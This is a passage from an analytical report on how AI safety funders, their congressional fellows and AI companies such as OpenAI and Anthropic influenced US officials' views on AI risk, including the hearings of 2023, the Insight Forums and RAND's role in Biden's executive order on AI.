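| Finding | What it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows in four senators' offices | Access | What each senator said about AI before and after the fellow came |
| Fellows in agencies and on committees | Access | What each of them worked on |
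| Two fellows at the September forum | Access | Anything they said there or wrote for a senator |
| Fellows' part in work on bills | Access, perhaps arguments | Drafts that show which passages a fellow wrote |
| The funder's preference for people who shared its focus | A reason to expect arguments | A memo in which a fellow made them |

The fellows' work on bills comes closest to showing that the network supplied arguments. A fellow who helps with a bill can put arguments into it, but may just as well spend the time checking definitions and arranging meetings. Under Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy, we would expect fellows to do a lot of work on bills even if they persuaded nobody.

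Heinrich's office shows why the missing evidence matters. Katz arrived in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, early enough to have influenced the senator. But his duties included supporting the Senate AI Caucus, so the office was already involved in AI when he came, though it may not have been particularly concerned about catastrophe. Heinrich's statements from 2021 and early 2022 would show whether it was.

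At a hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI recommended licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee, and Blumenthal announced his own licensing plans later that year. Under Open Philanthropy's timetable, congressional fellows would join their offices in either February or July 2023. A fellow in Blumenthal's office could therefore have helped prepare the hearing if they started in February, but would have arrived after Altman's testimony if they started in July. Horizon posted on 22 August 2023 that its new fellows were starting work "this summer", which makes July more likely, though the post covered the whole class and did not mention Blumenthal.

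Even if the fellow started in February, it would be unclear whether to credit the safety-advocacy network or OpenAI. The fellow had just left OpenAI and could have brought its view of licensing to the senator while being paid by the network.

### The fellowship since 2023

The programme has grown considerably since Politico wrote about it. In a job advertisement that closed in February 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service counted more than 80 full-time placements since 2022 and was preparing another 35 fellows for 2026, its largest class. By that summer it was recruiting for 2027, with a deadline of 30 August, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, no longer runs its own technology fellowship and directs applicants to its grants for people changing careers.

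Most of Horizon's placements came too late to explain why officials became alarmed in 2023, so its current size is not evidence of its influence that year. The alarm may even have caused some of the growth, since worried officials have more reason to want someone who understands AI.

A minority of Horizon's fellows work in Congress. In 2025 the Washington Examiner counted nine in congressional offices held by Republicans and six in offices held by Democrats. That is fewer than one in five of Horizon's 80 or more placements, compared with two in 15 for the first class. The true share could be higher, because the Examiner may have left out some committee staff and Horizon's total includes a few more months. Neither the party split nor Politico's list of four senators, two Democrats and two Republicans, suggests that the programme serves only one party.

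Horizon says it has many donors from across the political spectrum. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page of grant data compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. About 86 percent of that came from three of them. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million, the National Philanthropic Trust gave $7.5 million, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $6.5 million.

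The second and third of these sums are hard to trace. Both organisations manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor hands over money and later recommends where it should go. The charity that receives the grant reports the fund's manager as the source, so the public cannot see who recommended it. Moskovitz and Tuna therefore supplied at least 39 percent of the recorded money. If they also recommended all of the donor-advised grants, their share would be 86 percent. The filings contain no evidence that they did, but do not rule it out.

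The Examiner also reports that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million in seed funding. This may be the same $2,869,940 that the foundation recorded for the 2022 class, in which case much of it went to fellows and their hosts rather than to starting an institute. Adding both figures to Horizon's income could therefore count the same money twice.

Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to entrepreneurs, interviewed several current and former fellows for *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written when Horizon had placed a little over 50 people. Everyone who had finished the fellowship was still working in policy or public service, and the fellows interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter that work. Founders Pledge was making a case for donations, and it admitted that it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. It judged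 the programme by placements and jobs, and did not estimate what the fellows had changed in policy.

These later jobs make the network's access harder to count. Once an office hires its fellow, the taxpayer pays the salary, which ends the conflict of interest Stretton described, at least financially. The person still works there, with the same friends and opinions and probably more authority. But the job offer also suggests that the office valued the fellow's work after seeing it for months.

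### Fellows and chip policy in 2025

The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in 2025 with an article on export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support these rules. Horizon had published profiles of two fellows that mention the controls. One fellow's work at the House Foreign Affairs Committee included "supporting export controls". The other, a data scientist, went to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, and studied whether they could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to continue in government.

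The first fellow's profile is ambiguous. "Supporting export controls" could mean arguing for them or doing the staff work for a committee that already wanted them. The second profile is more informative because the research question links AI to biological danger, as people who study catastrophic risk do, though the bureau may have set that question.

The Examiner's main example was Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While he had a Horizon fellow, his office and that of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted letters raising concerns about Nvidia's relationship with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defence bill. The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the legislation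 and received no answer.

The fellow could have influenced the bill, given the order of events, so the claim passes a hoop test, but this doesn't show that the fellow did influence it. As the Examiner points out, national security hawks want to keep advanced chips from China for military reasons, and a senator can share that aim without fearing that AI will escape human control. The bill also fits the network's goals imperfectly, because giving American companies priority access to the best chips might speed up the development that safety advocates worry about. It would help to know whether Warren's office had a fellow too. If it didn't, its part in the letters suggests that a senator could reach this position without one.

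Horizon repeated that it takes no policy positions. An anonymous source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and that some are sceptical of both. This is not strong evidence, because the source is anonymous and friendly to the organisation. The Examiner also reports that some fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing heavy regulation. Anyone can check these essays, and they are good evidence that Horizon admits people who disagree with its main funder, though they do not show how many.

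### How to check a placement

Both Lazzaro and the Examiner attribute the placements in Congress to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which does not cover them, so a researcher should not expect to find an agreement under the act for a fellow in a senator's or representative's office. Which records exist depends on the host:

1. **Name and host.** For the first class, use Open Philanthropy's grant record. For later ones, start with Horizon's list of fellows and save a dated copy, because people change jobs and organisations rewrite their websites.
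2. **Senate offices.** Look for the supervisor's report required by Rule 41. Search under the names of the fellow and the supervisor, since the form may name an intermediary as the payer.
3. **House offices.** The House keeps no equivalent forms. The best substitutes are the office's own confirmation, the fellow's published biography and any mention in committee documents.
4. **Agencies.** Request the assignment agreement under the Freedom of Information Act, which applies to agencies and not to Congress.
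5. **Later employment.** Both chambers publish what they spend on salaries. A fellow whom somebody else pays should be missing from these accounts, and should appear in them once the office hires him or her.
6. **Money.** Horizon's tax returns are available from the Internal Revenue Service under its name or its tax number, 87-4657441. They show its grants to other organisations.

Horizon's own grants are a reason to search widely. Impala's grant data page *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to the TechCongress Foundation and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Some of this money may have paid for placements. Open Philanthropy's congressional fellows trained with an outside partner, and a Senate form might name such a partner as the source of a fellow's pay.

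The grant record and the biography name the same host for Katz. According to the biography, he started in the summer of 2022 and his portfolio covered technology, energy and the AI Caucus. The Senate form should show his exact start date and who paid him. None of these documents would show how he divided his time, so a researcher has to ask him or the office. The question is worth asking because Politico's list included a fellow who worked mainly on biotechnology.

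## How companies reached officials, and where the two camps overlap

AI developers could reach members of Congress without placing fellows in their offices. By June 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI had discussed AI with at least 100 members, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). The first class of Open Philanthropy's fellowship had put two people who worked on AI into Congress. By this count, the companies had far more contacts, but the count doesn't reflect how long each contact lasted.

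Some of these contacts would have worried officials and others would have calmed them. In the table below, a message counts as alarming if it was about catastrophe or national security, reassuring if it played down danger, and mixed if it did both.

| Date in 2023 | Occasion | Officials present | Message about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Altman's visit to Washington | Members of Congress, in several meetings | Mixed |
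| 4 May | White House meeting with four chief executives | Vice President Harris and nine senior officials; President Biden briefly | Unclear |
| 15 May | Dinner with Altman at the Capitol | 60 House members | Mostly reassuring |
| 16 May | Senate hearing with Altman | 13 senators | Mixed |
| 16 May | Altman's briefing on AI's security risks | Senate Intelligence Committee | Probably alarming |
| 25 July | Senate hearing with Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Members of a Judiciary subcommittee | Alarming |
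| 13 September | First AI Insight Forum | More than 60 senators | Mixed |
| 6 December | Eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios" | The four hosts and two other senators | Mixed |

### Altman's private meetings

As early as 2021, the year Open Philanthropy first advertised for fellows, OpenAI sent its chief scientist to show lawmakers DALL-E. The program makes pictures from text, which few people would have found frightening.

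Altman's visit to Washington in January 2023 was partly meant to calm people. He explained ChatGPT's uses and limits to lawmakers to head off misconceptions, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (2023). But he also told policymakers that OpenAI was on the path to artificial general intelligence. Those who knew the safety advocates' arguments might have found this alarming, while others might have taken it as a sales pitch.

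He also previewed GPT-4 that month at an Aspen Institute breakfast for members. OpenAI did not release the model until March, so officials could hardly have got this information elsewhere. If a member who attended had begun warning about AI's new abilities in February, OpenAI would be the most likely cause. The New York Times mentions no such member, and it reports that Altman said the new model had better security features.

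In March Altman warned Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, about AI's effect on jobs, telling him it could cut the working week from five days to one. Lieu was already worried about AI before they met, and had published an essay calling for a dedicated agency to police it. In May he and Representative Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, hosted the Capitol dinner. Altman entertained the guests for two and a half hours by having ChatGPT write a bill to name a post office after Lieu and a speech for Johnson to introduce it. The members chuckled and raised their eyebrows. The dinner may have persuaded some of them that AI was powerful, but that doesn't mean they thought it was dangerous.

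The next evening Altman spoke at a dinner that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia hosted for more than a dozen other senators. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's head of public policy, said Altman tried to accept as many such meetings as possible. He also requested some himself, so both sides were initiating contact.

Most of this would not have appeared in federal lobbying disclosures. Companies have to report how much they spend on lobbying, which issues they lobby on, and which chambers or agencies they contact, but not which members they met or what they discussed. A chief executive who lobbies for a few days a month normally doesn't have to register either, because the law covers people who spend at least a fifth of their working time for an employer or client lobbying.

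OpenAI reported about $260,000 in federal lobbying for 2023, less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy granted for its first class of fellows. By this measure OpenAI looks like the weaker side, just as the fellowship looked trivial next to the technology giants' lobbying total. Neither comparison accounts for any influence an evening with Altman had on officials.

### The White House meeting in May

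On 4 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google met Vice President Kamala Harris. According to the account the White House (2023) published that day, officials called the meeting "to share concerns about the risks associated with AI" and warned the executives about risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. Some of these risks could include catastrophe, but none is specific to it. The administration had already announced new AI measures that morning, so the meeting cannot have prompted them.

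Biden, who dropped in on the meeting, told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to The Ghana Report's *White House tells tech CEOs they have ‘moral duty’ on AI*. He must have formed that view before the meeting, perhaps from other briefings. But he also said he hoped the executives could "educate us" about what society most needed for its protection, so they could still shape his idea of the remedy even though he was already worried.

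The White House had a reason to present the meeting as a lecture to the executives, because voters might dislike companies advising the government on their own regulation. Two of the four executives also did not speak independently. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft's president told The New York Times that the two companies had coordinated their message before the meeting.

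### Two Senate hearings

Altman's Senate testimony on 16 May is the best-known example of a company warning officials, but the senators were already uneasy. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that before any witness spoke, Richard Blumenthal played a recording of software imitating his voice and called the loss of millions of jobs perhaps the biggest nightmare. Josh Hawley of Missouri asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

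Blumenthal then read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Altman did not correct him. He called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" and said he was very optimistic about the jobs of the future.

A senator had raised the subject of extinction but taken it to be about jobs, and Altman had not corrected him. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who was testifying beside Altman, told the senators that he did not think jobs were Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said he feared the industry could cause significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He still did not mention extinction.

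Altman's influence on the remedy is easier to see, because he proposed licensing and testing for the most capable models before Blumenthal announced his own plans. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. His surprise supports the idea that Altman's warning was persuasive because it seemed to go against OpenAI's interests.

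But the companies disagreed with each other. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and she assured the senators that these systems were within human control.

At the same hearing, Blumenthal put into the record a memorandum from an advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute, dated the day before. He had also met privately with OpenAI and IBM. We can't tell from the transcript which of these he took most notice of.

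On 25 July the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Amodei was much more specific than Altman had been (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply the hard-to-find knowledge needed for a biological attack. They found that systems at the time could fill in some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from this and saw a substantial risk that systems would fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers and government added safeguards.

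He also said that Anthropic had recently briefed a number of government officials, and that all of them found the results "disquieting". This is close to the evidence we would expect if a developer had caused the alarm, since Anthropic had findings that outsiders lacked and showed them to officials. But this account of the officials' reaction comes from Amodei, who named none of them and was asking for a policy response. He also noted that Jason Matheny of RAND had raised similar concerns in Senate testimony on 8 March, four months earlier and a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4.

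At the July hearing, senators of both parties expressed alarm about biological attacks, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023). Blumenthal said there that the future was "here and now." According to The Washington Times (2023), he then told the witnesses that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and added that they might be closer.

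Blumenthal's concern had therefore shifted from jobs to biological catastrophe in ten weeks. The testimony he had just heard is the most direct explanation, because he repeated its timetable and credited the witnesses. But he credited Russell and Bengio as well as Amodei, and Russell and Bengio had been among the lead signers of a public letter in March that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. His Horizon fellow may also have joined the office that month.

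### The Insight Forums

The companies had their largest audience at the first of Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums, on 13 September. Fortune (2023) reported that Schumer held it behind closed doors and invited all 100 senators. He said more than 60 came. NBC Bay Area lists ten current or former chief executives among the guests, including Altman, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

Company leaders emphasised different things at Schumer's forum. Musk warned of risks to civilisation, Sundar Pichai of Google talked about health and energy, and Zuckerberg stressed open systems, according to *In Show of Force, Silicon Valley Titans Pledge ‘Getting This Right’* (Kang, 2023). All 22 panellists raised their hands when Schumer asked whether government should regulate AI, but The Hill reports no clear consensus on how. Schumer had already announced his framework for AI legislation in June,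 so his interest could not have started with the forum.

Eight more forums followed, and the series had 165 guests in total, according to Fortune (2023). The eighth forum, on 6 December, was the only one whose name mentioned doomsday. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists two senators who attended any part of it besides the four hosts. The low turnout suggests a lack of interest in catastrophe, but senators may also have tired of the series, or come to the first forum for the celebrities. The forum on national security the same day drew only five senators besides the hosts.

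Schumer opened the doomsday forum by asking each of the 17 participants for their "p(doom)", their estimated probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could escape control, gave a double-digit figure. Others answered zero, and Russell told Miller that the zeros "coincided almost perfectly" with a financial interest in the matter.

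If Russell was right, people with money in AI were calming the senators that day, the opposite of what one would expect from the claim about company briefings. But Russell was himself part of the debate, and his description probably doesn't fit every company guest. Anthropic's chief scientist was there, and Amodei had told the Senate in July that the danger to humanity was at least potentially real. "The companies" may be too broad a category, because the investors and executives who saw no risk and the developers who warned of it were lobbying in opposite directions.

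Officials could also feel urgency about competing with China. At the national security forum, Schumer referred to China, its government or its investors eight times in about 450 words, and technology firms asked the government to make "big bets on AI". A senator could have left convinced that the country urgently needed to build AI faster.

Altman himself later moved in that direction. Fortune (2025) reported that at his next appearance before Congress, in May 2025, he stressed the race with China and warned against regulation that would slow American companies down. He still had little trouble getting meetings. According to Semafor, he was due in June 2026 to see Schumer, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Bernie Sanders, who wanted to discuss his own plan to take half the equity of the leading AI developers for a public fund. The meeting with Sanders would count as company access in a tally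 of meetings, but Sanders was hardly looking to OpenAI for guidance.

### Fellows whom technology companies helped to pay

Companies also helped fund congressional fellows, which was the advocates' best-known method. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund six AI fellows in the Senate. It appeared on 3 December 2023, seven weeks after Bordelon's article on Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed the fellows that October with the Banking Committee and with five senators: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly. Heinrich and Rounds already had Horizon fellows. Two of the six AAAS fellows had worked for large technology firms.

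The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI on strategy. At a dinner in July he told Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS, that the next regular class of fellows would not start until September 2024, which would leave Congress without specialists while it was debating AI. AAAS had the programme ready in about two months. Mundie wrote to friends, many of whom ran technology companies, to ask for money, and gave a small amount himself.

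AAAS said the five companies provided roughly 35 percent of the money, and that foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. One of the nonprofits was Horizon. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, cited an "urgent" need for AI talent in Congress and said the $150,000 came from "leftover general funds". Developers and the safety-advocacy network therefore both funded the same six fellows.

AAAS told Bordelon that none of the companies could influence who became a fellow or where they worked. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI said they had no part in selecting, training or placing fellows. Mundie said he had acted entirely on his own initiative, and OpenAI agreed that he had not acted for it. Microsoft declined to comment. A spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, said Brown would always stand up to industry.

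These replies are much like Horizon's, and they too overlook that a company can benefit without choosing the fellows if the programme attracts people who see AI as the industry does. Mundie said that good policy required talking to people who do the work, rather than "people that are opining". In AI, many of those people work at the companies that were funding the programme.

Tim Stretton of POGO, who had also criticised the Horizon placements, compared the arrangement to banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. The comparison fits this arrangement better than Horizon's, because the five companies sell AI systems or the chips they run on, and the foundation behind Horizon does not. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, made the case for technical fellows in general. As a congressional aide, he once had to ask a large technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill, and doing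 so made him deeply uncomfortable. An office with its own expert doesn't need to ask a company for that help. TechCongress had started with money from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and OpenAI, but Moore said it no longer took corporate donations.

The AAAS fellows probably did not cause officials' alarm. They arrived in October 2023, and Mundie had proposed them because Congress was already so interested in AI. Their arrival does make later causes harder to identify, because any subsequent change in Heinrich's or Rounds's office could have come from a Horizon fellow, a fellow partly funded by companies, or neither.

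Outside groups can also pay for congressional aides to travel, for example to visit a developer's offices. These trips are generally better documented than House fellowships. Aides need their ethics committee's approval beforehand and must later file a public report that lists the sponsor and the cost. But, as with the Senate's forms on fellows, the listed sponsor may be an intermediary, such as a nonprofit that takes company money.

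### Money and people that connect the two camps

Open Philanthropy gained a say in how OpenAI was run when it granted the company $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation, joined OpenAI's board at the time of the grant and stayed until 2021. The foundation received no shares because OpenAI was still a nonprofit, with a mandate to study whether AI could harm humanity. Karnofsky's board seat is one way Open Philanthropy could have influenced Altman's warnings in 2023. But Altman was already warning about superhuman machine intelligence by 2015, so he didn't need Karnofsky to suggest the subject.

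The links with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, are closer. Moskovitz invested in its first funding round. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. While running RAND, which was advising the government on AI, Matheny was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose some of the company's directors. He left the trust in December 2023.

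These ties have led to a charge of financial interest. If fellows funded by Moskovitz helped pass rules that Anthropic could meet more cheaply than its rivals, Anthropic's shares would rise and their owners would profit. Moskovitz has since moved his shares into a nonprofit vehicle, so any gain should go to charitable causes instead of to him. As for Matheny, Anthropic set up the trust so that its members would have no financial stake in the company.

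Both arrangements are good evidence against the suspicion that these men wanted to get rich. So is the fact that Open Philanthropy was spending heavily on AI risk four years before Anthropic existed. But funders can be biased even if they don't want money for themselves. If the proceeds of Anthropic shares pay for more work on AI safety, Anthropic's success enlarges the network's budget, which gives the network a reason to be lenient with the company.

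An AI company has also funded the kind of campaign that people usually associate with safety advocates. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By then, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put money into Leading the Future, a rival group that opposes stricter state rules. These donations cannot explain what officials felt in 2023, but anyone who studies officials' views in 2026 has to decide whether to group Public First Action with the safety advocates or with the companies.

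### Three ways to classify a mixed case

One rule is to assign each contact to whoever paid for it. Another is to assign it to the person's previous employer. A third is to ask who gains, meaning which side would be better off if the official followed the advice. The verdicts often differ:

| Case | By funder | By past employer | By who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal's fellow, 2023 | Network | Developers | Both |
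| The six AAAS fellows, 2023 | Mixed | Mostly neither | Unknown |
| Amodei's Senate testimony, July 2023 | Developers | Developers | Both |
| Matheny at RAND, autumn 2023 | Mostly neither | Neither | Both |
| Public First Action, 2026 | Developers | Partly network | Both |

Blumenthal's fellow changes sides completely, depending on whether one looks at the salary or the previous job.

Matheny is hard to classify for a different reason. He belongs to neither camp under the first two rules, because RAND gets most of its money from the US government and he joined it from the White House. But before the White House he was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, so counting that job would put him in the network.

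Public First Action's largest known donation came from an AI developer, but one of its two leaders, the former congressman Brad Carson, also heads an advocacy group that presses for AI safeguards.

Asking who gains is the least useful rule here, because licensing and testing could help both camps. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told The New York Times that Altman's proposals could benefit established companies like his. Yet Amodei told the Senate that rigorous testing might substantially slow AI development, and that this might be necessary. Whether a developer gains overall depends on how strict the tests are and how well its rivals cope, and nobody could have known either in 2023. The rule is easier to apply when the camps want different things, as they would with a bill to ban superintelligence.

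Which rule to use depends on the question. The funder matters most when looking for a possible conflict of interest. A person's career, including jobs before the most recent one, is a better guide to where an argument came from. The five cases are too few to show which camp had more influence, and they were chosen because they are hard to classify.

The safest course in a larger study is to run the comparison under each rule and see whether the answer changes. Few senators were openly alarmed about catastrophic risk in 2023, so moving one person, such as Blumenthal's fellow, from one camp to the other could change the answer.

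## Following a policy text back to its source

It is hard to find out when an official changed their mind, but a researcher can compare a policy's text line by line with the requests that came before it. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, is a good text to try this on. About six weeks later, Politico reported that staff at RAND, which had received grants from Open Philanthropy, had helped to write it.

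### What the order required of developers

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covers many subjects, including jobs, privacy and civil rights. The provision at issue is section 4.2, in which Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to make developers of certain powerful models report to the government. A company had to describe its plans for training a model and how it protected that training from attack. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how it kept them secure, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system do harm.

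The duty was directly about catastrophic risk. It covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Biden's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

Such dangers are hard to measure in advance, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in just under 12 days.

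Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president call on industry for national defence. Section 4.2 of his order used the Act only to demand information and gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model, so it fell well short of licensing. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

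### Politico's article about RAND

On 15 December 2023, Politico published an article by Brendan Bordelon whose introduction called RAND researchers "a driving force" behind the reporting requirements. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023) reproduces that introduction. According to Best of AI's summary, *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*, the article relied on a recording and an AI researcher.

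The recording is the better evidence. It captured a RAND staff meeting that October, where Jason Matheny, RAND's head, spoke about its work on the coming order. In a letter published by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, told Matheny he had "openly admitted" that RAND helped with the drafting, though that is a critic's wording. By Cruz's account, Matheny spoke days before Biden signed the order, and so well before Politico's article. He may, however, have wanted to impress his staff.

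Other details come from people whom the later accounts do not name. Liberty Nation reported that the AI researcher told Politico that RAND had been "the initial recommender for key provisions", which the researcher thought made it an "influence operation". Cruz, citing Politico, wrote that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, and his colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4. Cruz did not identify Politico's source, who may have been the same researcher.

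RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday acknowledged that RAND staff had a role in the drafting, according to CryptoRank's *RAND’s role in shaping Biden’s AI policy*. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that he described RAND's job as doing research and sharing it with policymakers. Cruz wrote that a RAND spokesperson had also described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND and its anonymous critic therefore agree that RAND made early recommendations, but disagree about how much it wrote and whether this was proper.

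### The grants and the critics' charge

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023 to spend at Matheny's discretion. He divided it among projects including a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school and a centre for research on China, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Cruz put the year's total at $16 million, which implies about $5.5 million from an earlier grant in April.

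*The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), an interview with Bordelon for Politico's newsletter, reports that some RAND employees worried that RAND had become a way to put effective altruism's ideas into policy. Bordelon said that Open Philanthropy's money often came with few conditions beyond a subject to work on. But he thought there was so much of it that think tanks had begun to repeat one another, and people who doubted the focus on existential risk hesitated to object publicly. RAND said the funding did not affect the substance of its recommendations.

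The dates partly support RAND. The October grant came too late to pay for much of the drafting. The April grant came after Matheny (2023) warned the Senate on 8 March, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, that AI was outpacing government policy. Open Philanthropy had funded the think tank he founded in 2019, and it cited his past work there and in the White House as a reason for giving RAND another $2.5 million. The grants may have given RAND more staff and time to promote views that Matheny already held.

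### Alstott's testimony and a licensing proposal

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, a short policy paper, may be the earliest version of Alstott's ideas. It is unsigned and undated, and it doesn't show who received it. It links to a research paper from April 2023, so it probably dates from that spring or later. Its proposals are so close to Alstott's later testimony that he probably wrote it or worked from it.

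The paper proposes that a company should need one licence to bring together more than about 1,000 advanced chips, another for a very large training run, and a third to release the resulting model. Anybody can copy a released model, so the government has to check it before release. To do that, it has to know who is training models, which means knowing who has the chips.

The paper also discusses ways to start without waiting for Congress. One is a section of the Defense Production Act that lets the president obtain information from industry. The paper says that using this section to make companies report their hardware, and perhaps their training runs, would be "a novel, though credible, use" of the law.

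On 19 September 2023, Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, made six requests to a Senate subcommittee. Three were directly about AI developers and the owners of large clusters:

| Alstott's request | What section 4.2 of the order did |
|---|---|
| Make owners of large clusters report them, secure them and check their customers | Required reports of clusters; planned identity checks only for foreign cloud customers |
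| Make developers of models above 10²⁶ operations protect them from theft | Required developers to report what protection they had |
| Have independent assessors test these models, and hold back unsafe ones | Required developers to report their own test results |

The other requests were for a safe way to share information about AI's faults and for two controls on gene synthesis. Cruz claimed that the order captured all six requests, but the table shows that this is an exaggeration. Alstott wanted the government to set requirements and stop unsafe models, while section 4.2 mainly made companies report what they were doing.

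### Senator Romney's response

Mitt Romney of Utah, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said in his opening statement, before any witness spoke, that he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful (transcript, Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). He added that senators had been receiving many briefings from "luminaries in the technology community". He had also heard the idea of tracking powerful chips but did not know whether it was realistic.

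Alstott then told the senators that existing AI could help terrorists with biological attacks, and that without safeguards a lone actor might eventually cause a pandemic that killed millions. After all three witnesses spoke, Romney said the hearing had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The word "underscored" suggests that the testimony strengthened a fear he already had.

The other two witnesses may have contributed to this. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies described cheap armed drones and engineered viruses. Dewey Murdick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which also had Open Philanthropy funding, was calmer and thought chatbots added little to the biological danger because the information was already easy to get. Romney's earlier alarm fits the account that companies made officials feel AI was urgent, but he did not say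 who the luminaries were or whether they had frightened him.

Romney was frightened and did not know what to do. He said he understood about half of the recommendations and doubted that senators could turn them into a bill, so he asked for a remedy that would put one person or agency in charge. RAND had one ready. Alstott replied that no part of government had clear responsibility for stopping an AI likely to kill millions, and he suggested several places in government that could take on the job.

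### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had published a framework for AI legislation on 8 September, eleven days before Alstott testified. According to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), the framework would require companies to get licences for models like GPT-4 and for "high risk" uses such as face recognition, and to test models before deployment.

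The unsigned licensing paper also proposes licences and testing before release. But its most distinctive ideas, a licence for gathering chips and a threshold set by computing power, do not appear in published accounts of the framework. The senators also included matters that the paper leaves out, such as consumers' control over personal data and strict limits on generative AI involving children (Lenhart, 2023, *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI*). The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the paper was their source.

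They could have gotten the idea of licensing from other sources. In his May testimony, Altman proposed licensing models above a threshold of capability, according to Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*. Blumenthal afterwards praised him to reporters for his willingness to commit to specific action, as Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reports. Murdick had also raised licensing with a House committee in June, as his think tank, CSET, pointed out.

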